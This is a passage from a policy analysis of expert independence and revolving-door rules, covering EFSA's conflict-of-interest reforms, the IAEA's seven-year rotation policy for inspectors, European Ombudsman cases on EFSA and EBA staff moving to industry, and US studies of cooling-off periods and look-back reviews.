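The most important change concerns outsourcing, which had grown from €8–9 million in 2019. National bodies such as food safety institutes can draft risk assessments for EFSA, but the two-year waiting period previously did not apply to their experts. Strict rules for a panel achieve little if someone with a recent industry job can write the draft. EFSA (2024) announced that these experts must now meet the same requirements as working group members when they do the same work.

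EFSA's Management Board used to handle its members' conflicts of interest itself, but the Executive Director now assesses their declarations on the advice of an ethics adviser. This is a limited improvement, since the board appoints the Executive Director. *EFSA Independence Framework* (Venier, 2025) also lists new checks on the declarations of people in EFSA's networks and its Advisory Forum, where national authorities meet. EFSA had previously collected these declarations without screening them.

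For less critical outsourced work, EFSA accepts a national body's place on an approved list and does not ask the individuals for declarations of interest. It already exempted some of this work, so the new rules partly formalise existing practice. EFSA chose this lighter control because it expects to outsource more and cannot screen everyone. The weakness is that member states choose the bodies on the list, and several experts told Economisti Associati that the criteria vary greatly between countries.

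The rules are also more lenient for people who attend meetings to review pesticide assessments and now work for a public institution. A recent job or consultancy with a company excludes them only from meetings about that company's dossiers. The experts this helps are often national officials, and governments would presumably object if EFSA rejected too many of them.

The sub-group rejected stricter screening for sensitive subjects and lighter screening for routine ones, arguing that EFSA would have to make political judgements about which subjects are sensitive. The two-year waiting period stayed, although the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament had called for five years in *We want to get rid of conflict of interests*.

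Some critics doubt that the earlier reform achieved anything. In *7 Amendments of Bas EICKHOUT related to 2023/2151(DEC)*, Eickhout (2023), a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, proposed that a parliamentary opinion say the reform had brought no "tangible change" in how EFSA selects experts. This is hard to reconcile with exclusion rates of 20% to 30%, unless EFSA replaced the experts it lost with others of similar background. Testbiotech's findings on the GMO panel suggest that this may have happened in at least one field.

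The available figures on recruitment and cost predate the 2025 rules, so the effect of those rules is still unknown. EFSA must review them by December 2027. The European Commission also had to evaluate EFSA's overall performance by 28 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches evaluation of EFSA's mandate* (2025).

### Are the opinions any better?

EFSA has barred current industry employees, shareholders and recent consultants from its panels and still filled them. It could do this because it limits most bans to the expert's own subject, accepts jointly funded research and invites the people it excludes as hearing experts. Michael Osterholm warned that excluding WHO's advisers with industry ties would mean excluding all the expertise. Without its allowances, EFSA would probably have had that problem, at least with GMOs and flavourings. Its experience therefore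 supports a targeted ban but not a ban on every commercial tie.

Neither side has good evidence on whether even the targeted ban has made the opinions more accurate. Pigeon, who co-wrote Corporate Europe Observatory's 2013 report, told Chemistry World that he could not name an EFSA opinion that members' industry links had influenced. He called this a "dead spot" in the report, and said that investigating it would have been a colossal task and that the authors were not toxicologists.

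EFSA cannot show that the ties had no influence, either. Ernst & Young praised the quality of its scientific work in an external evaluation, FoodBev reported, but general praise does not show whether experts with ties judged products more favourably. EFSA has also identified only 13 potential disagreements with other scientific bodies since 2006, which makes gross errors less likely, but those bodies recruit from the same pool of scientists and may share the same biases.

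The 2018 rules could be used to test whether industry ties made panels lenient. If ties did, unfavourable opinions should have become more common after the rules took effect, and most of all in the fields that lost 30% of their experts. However, the difference between 30% and 20% is small, and the products under review also changed over those years.

A better test, as with WHO's antiviral guidance, would be to give the same past applications to equally qualified scientists with and without industry ties. If the products' risks had since become clear, researchers could count each group's missed hazards and false alarms. If the group with ties missed more hazards, the bans would be protecting consumers. If the group without ties made more mistakes of both kinds, the bans would be making EFSA's science worse, even if they protected its reputation.

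## Whether fixed terms protect an inspectorate: the IAEA's rotation policy

Unlike EFSA's rules, which cover the ties that experts bring to the agency, the IAEA's rotation policy limits professional staff to about seven years unless they get an exemption. But inspectors who leave the IAEA often go home to work for their own government or a laboratory it funds, so the policy also gives them a reason to care what their government thinks of them.

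### How the limit works

The rotation policy comes from the Statute's requirement to keep permanent staff to a minimum. Zhang and Inomata (2012) describe the staff rules that apply it in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, written for the Joint Inspection Unit, which examines the management of UN organisations. Under those rules, a normal tour for professional staff is five years, which the agency may exceptionally extend by up to two years.

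The agency now describes the terms a little differently. The IAEA's web page *Professional staff* lists a first contract of three years and a normal maximum of seven, but no five-year tour. In April 2025, the agency advertised a 36-month contract for a safeguards inspector, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025).

The exemption, called a long-term appointment, extends a contract by five years at a time and can be renewed until the person retires. The staff rules allow it only if essential functions need continuity or there is another compelling reason in the agency's interest. The agency must also consider whether the person's conduct and performance are excellent and whether their expertise will stay useful for as long as they are likely to remain. An advisory panel discusses the candidates twice a year, and the Director General decides. In 2012 he was approving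 about 20 to 25 people after each meeting.

No written rule limits the number of exemptions, but Zhang and Inomata found that successive Directors General had kept to an informal ceiling of 40% of professional staff. In October 2011 the share was 39.5%. In the Department of Safeguards, which carries out the inspections, 54% of the 419 professionals had long-term appointments, compared with 18% in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation.

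On these figures, the Department of Safeguards held nearly two-thirds of the agency's long-term appointments. The limit therefore applied least in the department where a loss of independence would do the most harm. The department also employs analysts and engineers, so the share among inspectors may have differed.

### How many people leave because of it

In 2011, 2.1% of the agency's professional staff, or about 20 people, left because their contracts expired, and another 1.5% resigned. Zhang and Inomata conclude that less than 3.6% of staff, or fewer than 34 people, left because of rotation. This is an upper limit, since some of those who resigned must have had other reasons. More people retired that year (5.1% of staff) than left because of rotation.

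If the Director General approved 40 to 50 long-term appointments a year while 20 to 34 people left because of the limit, then roughly 54% to 71% of employees who reached the limit got an exemption. The true share may be lower, because some approvals may have been renewals for people who already had an exemption. Even so, someone nearing the limit had good reason to hope for one.

The agency's forecasts of departures seem to suggest that rotation has become less important since then.

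| | Forecast in 2011 | Forecast in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular professional staff | 950 | 1,136 |
| Expected to leave within seven years | 550 (58%) | 360 (32%) |
| Of whom retiring | No breakdown | 277 |
| Of whom already on a final contract | No breakdown | 83 |

The two forecasts probably count different things. The later one, in the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), includes only retirements and people already on their last contract. An inspector who joined in 2024 will reach the seven-year limit in 2031, well within the forecast period, but the forecast excludes her because she is not yet on her last contract.

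In the two years to June 2025, 249 people left. At that rate about 870 would leave in seven years, which confirms that 360 is too low an estimate of all departures. The 2011 forecast may have included everyone due to reach the limit, which would explain much of the drop from 58% to 32%, but without a breakdown this is a guess. The drop is therefore not evidence that the agency has relaxed its policy.

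### What the policy is for

Zhang and Inomata list several benefits of rotation. It brings in people with recent experience of laboratories and nuclear installations, and lets the agency change its mix of skills quickly when its programmes change. It creates vacancies for women, younger candidates and people from under-represented countries, and may help the agency deal with poor performers. Former staff also take what they have learned back to their national institutions.

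The list does not include independence from governments. The closest item is that rotation keeps the agency's staff as technically qualified as their national counterparts, who will then respect them, but this concerns competence. The IAEA gives much the same reasons on its website, saying that rotation brings in fresh knowledge and that member states benefit when their nationals return. One aim of the policy is therefore for staff to move from the agency to national institutions.

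The IAEA also protects its independence through other rules, such as the Statute's ban on outside instructions. Its *Provisional Staff Regulations* describe staff responsibilities as "not national but exclusively international". But an inspector can obey these rules and still wonder how a report will affect her career prospects at home.

Some of the stated benefits of rotation are real. In 2011 women held 24% of regular professional posts. By 2025 they made up 51.3% of professional staff, on a somewhat wider count that includes temporary staff. Of the 175 people appointed to regular posts in the previous two years, 148 were women. The agency could hardly have changed so fast if everyone had stayed until retirement, although retirements and resignations also created many of the vacancies.

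Governments like the policy more than staff do. Zhang and Inomata met representatives of the few member states that made themselves available, including China, Egypt, India, South Korea and South Africa. Most of them wanted to keep the policy, as did most of the agency officials interviewed, though both groups saw room for improvement. Most of the 37% of staff who answered a survey opposed the policy or wanted to reform it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since governments get trained people back while staff have to find new jobs.

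Under the rotation policy, a returning inspector also brings her government inside knowledge of how the agency works. An honest government can use this knowledge to keep better records and prepare properly for inspections, but a government with something to hide could use it to improve its concealment.

### Where American staff go

Some governments make formal arrangements for people who serve at the IAEA. US re-employment rules, for instance, give up to three years' coverage to presidential appointees and elected officers who join the agency within 90 days of leaving their posts (*5 C.F.R. § 352.403*). Most staff are less senior and have to look for work when they leave.

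In *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, Gallucci and Poe (2015) asked Americans who had worked in safeguards at the IAEA what had happened to them afterwards. They did the study at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the part of the US Department of Energy that works on nuclear safeguards. They interviewed 11 people by telephone and then sent an online survey to 35, of whom 20 replied. Poe left for a job at the IAEA during the study.

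Of the 20 people who answered the survey, 12 had held posts at the agency that their own governments funded, six as junior professional officers and six as "cost-free experts". The other eight had been salaried staff. Seven of the 11 interviewees had held government-funded posts.

An expert whose government pays her while she works at the IAEA is tied to a party that the agency oversees. Fixed terms do not remove this tie, which exists from her first day. It may matter little if she maintains software, but more if she analyses a state's nuclear programme. Government-funded posts remain common. Sixteen states had arrangements to fund junior officers in 2025, and they paid for 57 in the two years to June.

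None of the interviewees had looked for work outside safeguards when they went home, and US national laboratories were recruiting people like them. Many were disappointed by the jobs they got. Of the 20 survey respondents, eight spent almost all their time on safeguards, but nine spent less than a day a week on them, including five who spent none. They mostly blamed a lack of funding. One had become a product manager at a software company, another worked for a committee of the House of Representatives, and a few were working for the IAEA again.

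Employers often did not seem to value the respondents' safeguards experience. Twelve respondents said their employer did not properly recognise or use their expertise, and 11 said it did, with some ticking both answers. One former inspector thought colleagues saw inspectors as people who "just fill out forms". A senior safeguards official said most government recruiters did not count time at the IAEA towards career progression.

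These answers weaken the idea that governments reward inspectors for leniency, at least in the United States. An employer who gives little weight to an inspector's years at the agency is unlikely to reward her much for a favour she did there. But an inspector may still worry about offending a potential employer if jobs are scarce, and these respondents described fierce competition for safeguards funding. Most of that funding comes from the US government, so even an American who could work at several laboratories may depend on one funder.

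Gallucci and Poe designed the study to find out whether the United States was making good use of its returning staff. They did not ask whether the prospect of going home had affected anyone's work at the agency, and only three survey respondents described themselves as inspectors. The United States also has a large nuclear sector, whereas an inspector from a country with a single nuclear authority has fewer places to go if that authority does not want her back.

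### Going home or asking to stay

An inspector who expects to work for her government again has a reason not to embarrass it. She may have this reason even when inspecting another country, because her government may care about a report on an ally. A permanent inspector has much less to fear, so fixed terms may make inspectors less independent than jobs for life would.

The exemption complicates this. Suppose an inspector reaches the seven-year limit with ten years left to work. The agency pays her 100 a year, her home country's nuclear authority would pay her 70, and her next-best job would pay 40. She is certain to get the job at the authority unless she reports something her government would rather she left out, which would reduce her chance to 80%.

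- If the agency never grants exemptions, the report costs her 60, which is a 20% chance of losing 300 over ten years.
- If she has a 60% chance of an exemption whatever she reports, the cost falls to 24, because she needs the job at home in only 40% of cases.
- If the report also lowers her chance of an exemption to 50%, the cost rises to 60 again.
- If the report raises that chance to 70%, she gains 12 by making it.

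The possibility of an exemption can therefore protect an inspector from her government, but only if the agency does not punish difficult findings. That depends heavily on how the Director General uses his discretion. He may value an inspector who finds what others missed, or prefer one who causes no diplomatic trouble. The 35 states on the Board of Governors appoint him, with the approval of all the member states, so he has some reason to avoid such trouble himself.

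Zhang and Inomata worried about how the agency chose whom to keep, not about rotation itself. Their interviewees described two equally competent people, both needed by the agency and both recommended for long-term appointments. Because of the ceiling, only one could stay, and nobody gave a convincing reason for the choice. When staff cannot tell why some people may stay, they can easily suspect that being agreeable helps. Zhang and Inomata recommended that the Director General apply the criteria strictly and consistently and document each decision. This would protect independence as well as fairness, because an inspector could check whether a difficult report had counted against her.

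She can also complain to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from the IAEA and many other international bodies. In its legal yearbook, the United Nations (1994) lists the duty to protect a staff member's independence among the issues in *Jiang v. International Atomic Energy Agency*, a case about the agency's decision not to extend a fixed-term contract. It also notes that such decisions are discretionary but open to review.

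In a later case, the agency did not interview an employee who applied to head a section when he had two years left before the seven-year limit. It argued that, for continuity, it did not consider people on one-year final contracts. But it had interviewed two others who were also close to the limit and held slightly different contracts. The tribunal found that the agency had treated him unequally and awarded him €5,000, according to Fauth (2009), the employee's lawyer, in *ILOAT Update*.

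The practice that the agency defended in this case may make inspectors less independent. If a final contract rules a person out of other posts at the agency, she has to look for an outside employer while she is still making findings. Credit analysts were most generous to companies they were about to join, so an inspector's last year or two may be the riskiest. But with a fixed term, the agency knows well in advance when that period will begin, and it could move her to less sensitive work or have a colleague check her findings.

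The tribunal is unlikely to give staff a general right to stay. It dismissed a complaint about the IAEA's tenure policy in Judgment 2702, which *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session* (Fauth, 2011) lists in a table of cases. Fauth's client won, but because the agency had treated him differently from colleagues in the same position.

The case against fixed terms is plausible but still lacks direct evidence about nuclear inspectors. Zhang and Inomata describe the drawbacks of rotation, including hardship and low morale, but mention no inspector who softened a finding to protect a career at home. The argument depends on the incentives inspectors face and on studies of patent examiners and credit analysts, whose later employers were private companies.

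### Familiarity and lost memory

By replacing inspectors, rotation solves two problems that long service can cause. An inspector who has visited the same plants for 15 years may have grown too close to the people who run them, and her methods may be out of date.

However, the agency could end an inspector's relationship with one group of plant operators by sending her to other countries instead of dismissing her. Reassignment would not make her depend on her government for a job. The agency already moves some people internally, and reported 52 career development reassignments among its professional staff in the two years to June 2025. Internal moves would not bring in recent knowledge from outside, so the agency would still need some turnover. But if the main worry is inspectors' familiarity with operators, reassignment addresses it with less harm to their independence.

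The agency's Secretariat calculated that rotation saves money. It compared two people who each serve seven years with one person who serves 14. Replacing the first person cost an extra €74,000 but saved €150,000, for a net saving of €76,000, or about €5,400 a year for each post.

A new inspector's slow start could easily cancel this small saving. If a professional costs the agency €150,000 a year (an invented figure), the €76,000 saved pays for about six months of work. A new inspector who needed more than six months to become as useful as the person she replaced would cost more than the policy saved, unless the Secretariat had already included that time in its €74,000. The calculation also seems to leave out the cost of missing a discrepancy that a more experienced inspector would have noticed.

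Experienced people also take undocumented knowledge with them when they leave. Zhang and Inomata heard of key staff who had left without preparing essential information for their successors. In some cases this seriously disrupted work and damaged the agency's reputation with its partners. For an inspectorate, the lost knowledge might include why a colleague once doubted a state's explanation, or what a building looked like before its owners altered it. Good records can preserve some of this. The agency was improving its handover procedures in 2012, but interviewees said the procedures still needed urgent attention.

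Frequent turnover also requires more training, but the agency spent little on it. Its approved training budget for 2010 was 0.38% of its regular budget, while many other UN organisations typically spent about 1%. Recruitment was slow too. In 2011 the agency took an average of 15 weeks to draft a vacancy notice and another 23 weeks from advertising the post to approving an appointment. It now says it usually needs six to nine months after the application deadline. Since it knows years ahead when a fixed term will end, it could start recruiting early enough for the successor to overlap with the departing employee, but this requires money. In June 2025 it had 199 vacancies among 1,335 regular professional posts, partly because budget constraints had delayed recruitment.

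These costs are probably why the Department of Safeguards has so many long-term appointments. If the seven-year limit applied to all inspectors, the agency would regularly lose the people who knew a country's nuclear programme best. Exempting about half the department is a sensible way to keep some of that knowledge while still bringing in newcomers. But inspectors on fixed terms may soon need jobs from their governments, so they are less free than their long-term colleagues to ignore what those governments want.

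### Stricter limits at other inspectorates

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that states comply with the chemical weapons ban, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions, have similar policies. *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a Japanese study of tenure limits and job security at international organisations, calls both "non-career" organisations. They generally offer only fixed-term contracts and limit total years of service, whereas the UN and many other bodies give some staff permanent contracts.

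According to the study, people consider such policies effective at stopping a bureaucracy from growing too large and rigid. The IAEA has a different reason, which is to send trained people home, but neither reason concerns independence from governments. The study warns that these organisations have to keep their work continuous and consider the cost of recruiting and training replacements.

Zhang and Inomata wrote in 2012 that everyone covered by the limits at the OPCW and the CTBTO had to leave, without exception. Under such a strict limit, no inspector would have to please the head of the organisation to stay, but every inspector would have to find another employer, and for many this would be their own government. In the invented example, this is the case in which the inspector loses 60 because of the difficult report.

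The CTBTO's limit was less strict, at least a few years earlier. Fauth describes rules that let the organisation keep someone beyond seven years if it needed their memory or expertise. It was supposed to advertise the post, interview candidates and compare them with the current holder to judge whether that person's knowledge was really essential. This procedure has a clear advantage over the IAEA's, because others can check the decision against the outside candidates, but it takes much more work than a panel that meets twice a year.

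The procedure did not prevent abuse. In one case, the CTBTO hired someone without following its usual recruitment process and gave him the same duties as an employee who was nearing the limit. It then abolished the employee's post instead of advertising it, and refused to extend the employee's contract. The ILO tribunal accepted that the CTBTO could abolish the post, but found that it had acted in bad faith and without transparency, and awarded the employee €30,000 in damages.

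The tribunal has not always objected to such limits. In Judgment 2660, it dismissed a complaint about the OPCW's tenure policy (listed in Fauth, 2008, *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 103rd Session*). An organisation can apparently make people leave on a fixed date, but if it makes exceptions, it has to follow its own rules in choosing whom to keep. That protection may matter more to an inspector whose findings have annoyed a government than whether the limit is seven years or ten.

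## Whether rules on leaving work: notice, cooling-off periods and review of past decisions

An agency whose staff leave after a fixed term, as most IAEA professionals do, must also decide which jobs they may take next. EU agencies can forbid a former employee's new job or attach conditions to it. Yet EFSA and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps regulate and supervise Europe's banks, both let senior people move to industry. The European Ombudsman found maladministration, or a failure to act properly, in both cases.

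### An email four days late

The head of EFSA's GMO unit left in March 2008 after five years in the post. Testbiotech's *EU Ombudsman* (2013) names her as Suzy Renckens and her new employer as Syngenta, which sells genetically modified plants. The EU staff rules required her to tell EFSA about the job before she started it. Instead, she emailed her former colleagues and the GMO panel on 19 May, four days after starting, to say she would be among those asking about progress on specific files.

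The email apparently never reached EFSA's human resources department, according to the European Ombudsman. When Testbiotech asked about the move in November 2009, EFSA had to write to Renckens to find out where she worked. By then she had already met EFSA as an industry representative. EFSA later listed five meetings and workshops she attended in this role within two years of leaving.

EFSA had raised no objection because Renckens only ran the panel's secretariat and had no vote on its opinions. The Ombudsman at the time, Nikiforos Diamandouros, accepted that EFSA might be right that there was no conflict of interest. But he thought EFSA had focused too narrowly on whether she took decisions and should have compared her old work with her new job. After five years she knew how EFSA and its panels worked, and the new job seemed to involve close contact with them. A former employee can use such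 knowledge and contacts even if she never had a vote.

Testbiotech argued that she also had influence before she left, because a unit head prepares decisions, drafts guidelines and meets companies. This is plausible, but Diamandouros was examining how EFSA had handled her move, not whether she had favoured anyone while she worked there. EFSA said it knew of no evidence that she had broken her duty of confidentiality.

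EFSA also said it had assessed the move in 2008, but it could not produce a note, an email or a decision to prove it. Diamandouros found it hard to see why EFSA would have needed to ask about her job in December 2009 if it had already assessed the move. He also doubted that EFSA's silence counted as consent, since the rule that treats silence as consent is meant for employees who report a job before they start it.

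Testbiotech complained to the Ombudsman on 24 March 2010, a week before the end of the two-year period in which EFSA had power over Renckens's new jobs. The Ombudsman, Diamandouros, closed the case in May 2013, so his findings could only affect later departures.

### What EFSA changed and what it would not admit

Diamandouros sent EFSA three draft recommendations in December 2011:

- EFSA should make clear that negotiating a future job can itself be a conflict of interest, and should require staff to disclose such negotiations in good time.
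- EFSA should acknowledge that it broke its procedural rules and did not assess Renckens's move thoroughly enough.
- In similar cases, EFSA should obtain a proper description of the old and new jobs and any links between them, assess the move as thoroughly as possible, and record the result.

EFSA only partly followed the recommendation on negotiations. Staff now had to declare job talks with any employer that had an interest in EFSA's work, but EFSA would treat the talks as a conflict of interest only if the employee had received an offer and her tasks affected EFSA's decisions. Diamandouros thought this test too narrow. Under it, EFSA would probably have cleared Renckens again, because it maintained that she had no influence on decisions. The declaration form also had space for past and current interests but not for a future job.

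EFSA did not follow the recommendation to acknowledge its failure. It insisted that it had made an assessment and regretted only that it had not recorded it. It explained that Renckens was its first employee to join a company in a relevant industry, and claimed for the first time that she had said she had no new job lined up. Diamandouros pointed out that EFSA offered no evidence for this claim.

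He accepted that EFSA had met the recommendation on future cases. When another employee left for industry in 2011, EFSA's lawyers compared his old and new tasks in writing. The Executive Director then barred him for a year from contacting former colleagues and EFSA's experts to obtain non-public documents. This was a clear improvement, although EFSA would have struggled to detect a breach made by private telephone call.

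The new procedure did not cover board members, who are not employees. In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's Management Board, Diána Bánáti, left to run the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food and chemical companies fund. EFSA regarded the job as incompatible with her seat, and she resigned from the board at once. She therefore did not hold both posts at the same time, but the staff rules on leaving did not apply to her and she had no waiting period. The board did not assess products, but it appointed the members of the scientific panels, so its chair had contacts and knowledge that were valuable to industry.

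### Conditions that nobody could check

On 1 August 2019 Adam Farkas, the EBA's Executive Director, told its chair that he was leaving to run the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and lobbies the EBA. Unlike Renckens, he gave notice six months before starting his new job. The EBA assessed the move, recorded its reasons and imposed conditions, so it did most of what Diamandouros had asked of EFSA.

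The European Ombudsman said the EBA's conditions went well beyond the legal minimum. For two years, Farkas could not lobby EBA staff or contact them professionally. For 18 months after leaving, he could not help AFME or its members on subjects he had worked on in his last three years at the EBA. He could never disclose confidential information, and he spent his last three months there on paid leave.

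Emily O'Reilly, who had succeeded Diamandouros as Ombudsman, still concluded in May 2020 that the EBA should have forbidden the move. She wrote that if this case did not justify a ban, no case would. She argued that Farkas could not forget what he knew, and that it would influence his decisions at AFME even if he never disclosed it. The EBA also could not tell whether he was advising AFME's staff on how to lobby. It said that Farkas was primarily responsible for applying the conditions.

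O'Reilly did not show that Farkas broke any condition. She argued that outsiders had no way of knowing whether he had, which is a serious weakness for a body that depends on trust. A ban on one employer is much easier to enforce than a ban on certain conversations, because anyone can see who runs a lobby group. A two-year ban would not have made Farkas forget what he knew, but some of it would have been out of date by the end.

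Farkas did not give notice until 15 weeks after a recruitment firm approached him on 18 April. Until then he kept all his duties, including work on how the EU would apply Basel III, the international standards for banks. AFME interviewed him between May and July, and in July he agreed to circulate its position papers inside the EBA. The EBA argued that his tasks in this period created no risk of a conflict of interest. But as a candidate to run AFME, he had a reason to please it before it made him an offer.

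After Farkas gave notice, the EBA took 53 days to cut off his access to confidential information. He was on leave for three weeks of that time and then withdrew from regulatory matters, which reduced the risk. O'Reilly still treated the delay as a separate instance of maladministration.

The EBA accepted all of O'Reilly's recommendations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*, the EBA adopted criteria for forbidding moves and began mentioning the restrictions in job advertisements. It also forbade Farkas from becoming a non-executive director of a lobby group for the British financial industry. Staff must now tell their manager about job negotiations that could appear to affect their independence. As O'Reilly noted, though, the EBA can act only once it knows about an application, so the rule still depends on the employee's honesty.

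### Who is covered now

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations still requires former officials to report new jobs and allows institutions to forbid them from taking those jobs. It now also bars former senior officials, in principle, from lobbying their old institution for 12 months on matters they were responsible for. The EU courts give institutions wide discretion in using these powers. The Farkas case suggests that the EBA's reluctance to use its powers was a bigger problem than any lack of them.

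The United Nations Secretariat has much narrower rules. A 2006 bulletin from the Secretary-General restricts only former staff who took part in procurement. For one year after leaving, they may not work for a supplier they dealt with in their last three years of service, and for two years they may not approach the UN on someone else's behalf about procurement matters they were responsible for. The bulletin does not cover people who inspect, assess or advise. It also does not bind the IAEA or WHO, which have their own staff rules.

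In 2017 the Joint Inspection Unit, which had earlier examined the IAEA's rotation policy, reviewed conflict-of-interest rules across the UN system. It recommended that the heads of UN organisations identify and register situations that could expose their organisations to conflicts of interest. An inspector's next job would be an obvious situation for an inspectorate to register.

Even the EBA's stricter policy would not help much at the IAEA. The EBA normally suspends a staff member's access to confidential information when they announce a new job, but it exempts jobs in the European public sector and at international organisations. This is reasonable for a bank regulator, because a finance ministry gains little from a lenient finding about a private bank. At the IAEA, however, the public employer may be the party under inspection. Yet banning inspectors from returning to government service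 would defeat one purpose of the rotation policy and leave many of them without a suitable job.

### Electricity prices after a ban

Between 1960 and 1996, many American states introduced restrictions on officials' later jobs, in different years. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used these differences in timing to test whether the laws affected electricity prices, which state utility commissioners regulate. If commissioners had kept prices high to please future employers, prices should have fallen in states that passed a law, compared with states that had not. The laws covered public employees generally and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so high electricity prices probably did not cause states to pass them.

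Industrial customers paid 5% to 9% less in the first four years after a law, but the effect then disappeared. Households and commercial customers saw no significant change. The drop may overstate the laws' effect, because industrial prices in these states were already about 4% lower, by the same measure, in the year before the law. That earlier difference could be due to chance.

Law and Long suggest that regulators eventually had to let companies pass on rising costs, and that utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions or more lobbying. The pattern could also mean that commissioners had never been very lenient. Price is an indirect measure of leniency, since a low price may reflect pressure from large industrial customers rather than an impartial decision.

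The laws may also have affected who served and for how long. Law and Long found career information for 97 of the 129 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005. Those whom the law barred from working on their previous cases had served about three years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) also found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise.

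These comparisons are weaker evidence than the price study because they look across different states instead of following the same state before and after a law. States that restrict later jobs may differ in other ways that affect whom they appoint. The sample is also small, as Law and Long acknowledge. Still, an inspectorate should take the possible loss of expertise seriously, because expert judgement is most of what it offers governments.

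### Officials who turn down a pay rise

American federal officials whose basic pay reaches a certain level ($172,400 in 2021) face extra restrictions for one year after leaving. They may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action, or represent or advise foreign entities. They may still take a job in the industry and advise colleagues behind the scenes, so the rule, like most of the EBA's conditions, bans certain activities rather than working for a particular employer.

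*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses about 22 million yearly employment records from 2004 to 2021 to look for officials who kept their pay just below this level. For each agency, it uses a smooth curve to estimate how many people would normally earn each salary, then compares this with the actual number. If the curve predicted 100 people just above the threshold and only 51 people earned that much, the other 49 had presumably stayed below it to avoid the restriction.

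They express an official's choice as an equation:

Δ*w* / *w* = λθτ / (*r* − μ)

The left side is the share of pay that an official would give up to stay below the threshold *w*. It rises with the rate at which private job offers arrive (λ), the attractiveness of private work compared with government work (θ), and the fraction of private pay that the restriction would cost her (τ). The discount rate *r* and pay growth μ convert these future losses into a present value. If a stricter rule doubled τ, she would give up twice as much pay to avoid it.

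Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusual clusters of officials paid just below the pay threshold in 33 agencies, including several financial regulators. In those agencies, an average of 49% of officials who would otherwise have earned just above the threshold accepted lower pay to stay below it, giving up about $6,400 a year. This is 7.4% of the average federal salary but less than 4% of pay at the 2021 threshold.

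The restriction did not apply at the SEC until the agency's exemption ended in 2013. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant clustering there only after that change, so the restriction is the likely cause. They also found that SEC lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions once the restriction applied to them. This is the best evidence that a waiting period can reduce leniency, though it comes from one agency, and bringing more actions does not always mean better enforcement.

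Law firms have been found to tend to hire the SEC's harsher lawyers, perhaps because they want lawyers with a strong record. The hope of a job could still make those lawyers somewhat less strict than they would otherwise be.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that agencies with clustering imposed fewer rules and less paperwork than others. This is weaker evidence of leniency because, as they acknowledged in their July 2023 draft, agencies do not develop clusters at random. Whatever makes an agency's staff attractive to industry may also affect how many rules it writes.

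The main estimates changed considerably during 2023. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarises the version that Kalmenovitz presented in April.

| Estimate | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with clustering | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of officials who responded | 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Annual pay given up | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,400 |
| Predicted rise in leniency if the restriction ended | Almost 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

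All three versions found that some officials avoid the restriction, but the exact size of the response is uncertain. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behaviour among US congressional staff, who kept their pay below the threshold for a one-year limit on lobbying.

The October draft predicts that extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5%. This does not show that waiting periods are generally ineffective, because the restriction covers only about 2% of federal employees, leaves most private jobs open and is easy to avoid by declining a promotion. An inspectorate could prevent such avoidance by basing its rule on what people inspected instead of what they earned. That rule would have covered Renckens if it had applied to everyone who prepared the panel's work.

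### Checking the decisions already made

A cooling-off period restricts what an inspector does after she leaves, but it does not correct a lenient finding she made before. A look-back review does this by re-examining a person's past decisions about their new employer. The EBA's conditions, for example, did not require such a review of what Farkas had done while AFME was recruiting him.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires a credit rating agency to review past ratings when an analyst goes to work for a company she helped to rate, or for the issuer, underwriter or sponsor of a security she helped to rate. The agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced ratings she took part in during the year before the rating action. If it did, the agency must decide whether the current rating needs to change, and then publish a corrected rating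 or confirm the existing one. Agencies must also report some of these moves to the SEC, which makes the reports public.

Look-back review can catch favours that notice rules miss. An inspector who hopes for a job but has discussed it with nobody has nothing to declare. If the company later hires her, a reviewer can examine her earlier findings about it. If the review goes back far enough, it does not depend on her honesty about when negotiations began. A one-year review would have covered the whole period in which AFME was recruiting Farkas, but an inspector might be lenient for longer than a year to build up goodwill.

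Review also makes a favour less valuable to the company. Suppose a lenient finding is worth 2,000 to a company, and rewarding the inspector with a job costs it 1,500 more than her work is worth. The company gains 500. If a review has a 30% chance of reversing the finding before the company benefits, the finding is worth 1,400 on average, and offering the reward loses the company an average of 100. Review can therefore deter favours even when the inspector has left and the agency can no longer dismiss her.

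The patent examiners who favoured their later employers were also more generous to other law firms nearby. A review that covered only the actual employer would miss those favours, and any from an inspector who hoped for a job but never got one. Reviewing past decisions also doesn't stop former officials from using their access and inside knowledge, so an agency that introduced reviews would still need a cooling-off period.

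The reviewer may also be reluctant to find fault, because a rating agency that reverses an old rating admits a mistake to investors, and an inspectorate that reverses a clean report admits one to governments. A reviewer who knows that the inspector has joined the company may make the opposite error and treat every favourable finding as suspicious. An agency could reduce both problems by giving an independent reviewer a mixture of the inspector's cases and her colleagues', without saying who handled which.

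At the IAEA, another inspector could re-examine the stored evidence, but nobody can repeat a conversation at a plant or see a room as it was on the day of the inspection. EFSA could repeat much of an assessment because it has the companies' applications and its own published opinions. Testbiotech complained in 2013 that EFSA had never re-evaluated decisions and standards that experts with ILSI ties had influenced. A review of those decisions would be a fair response, and it might equally show that they were sound.

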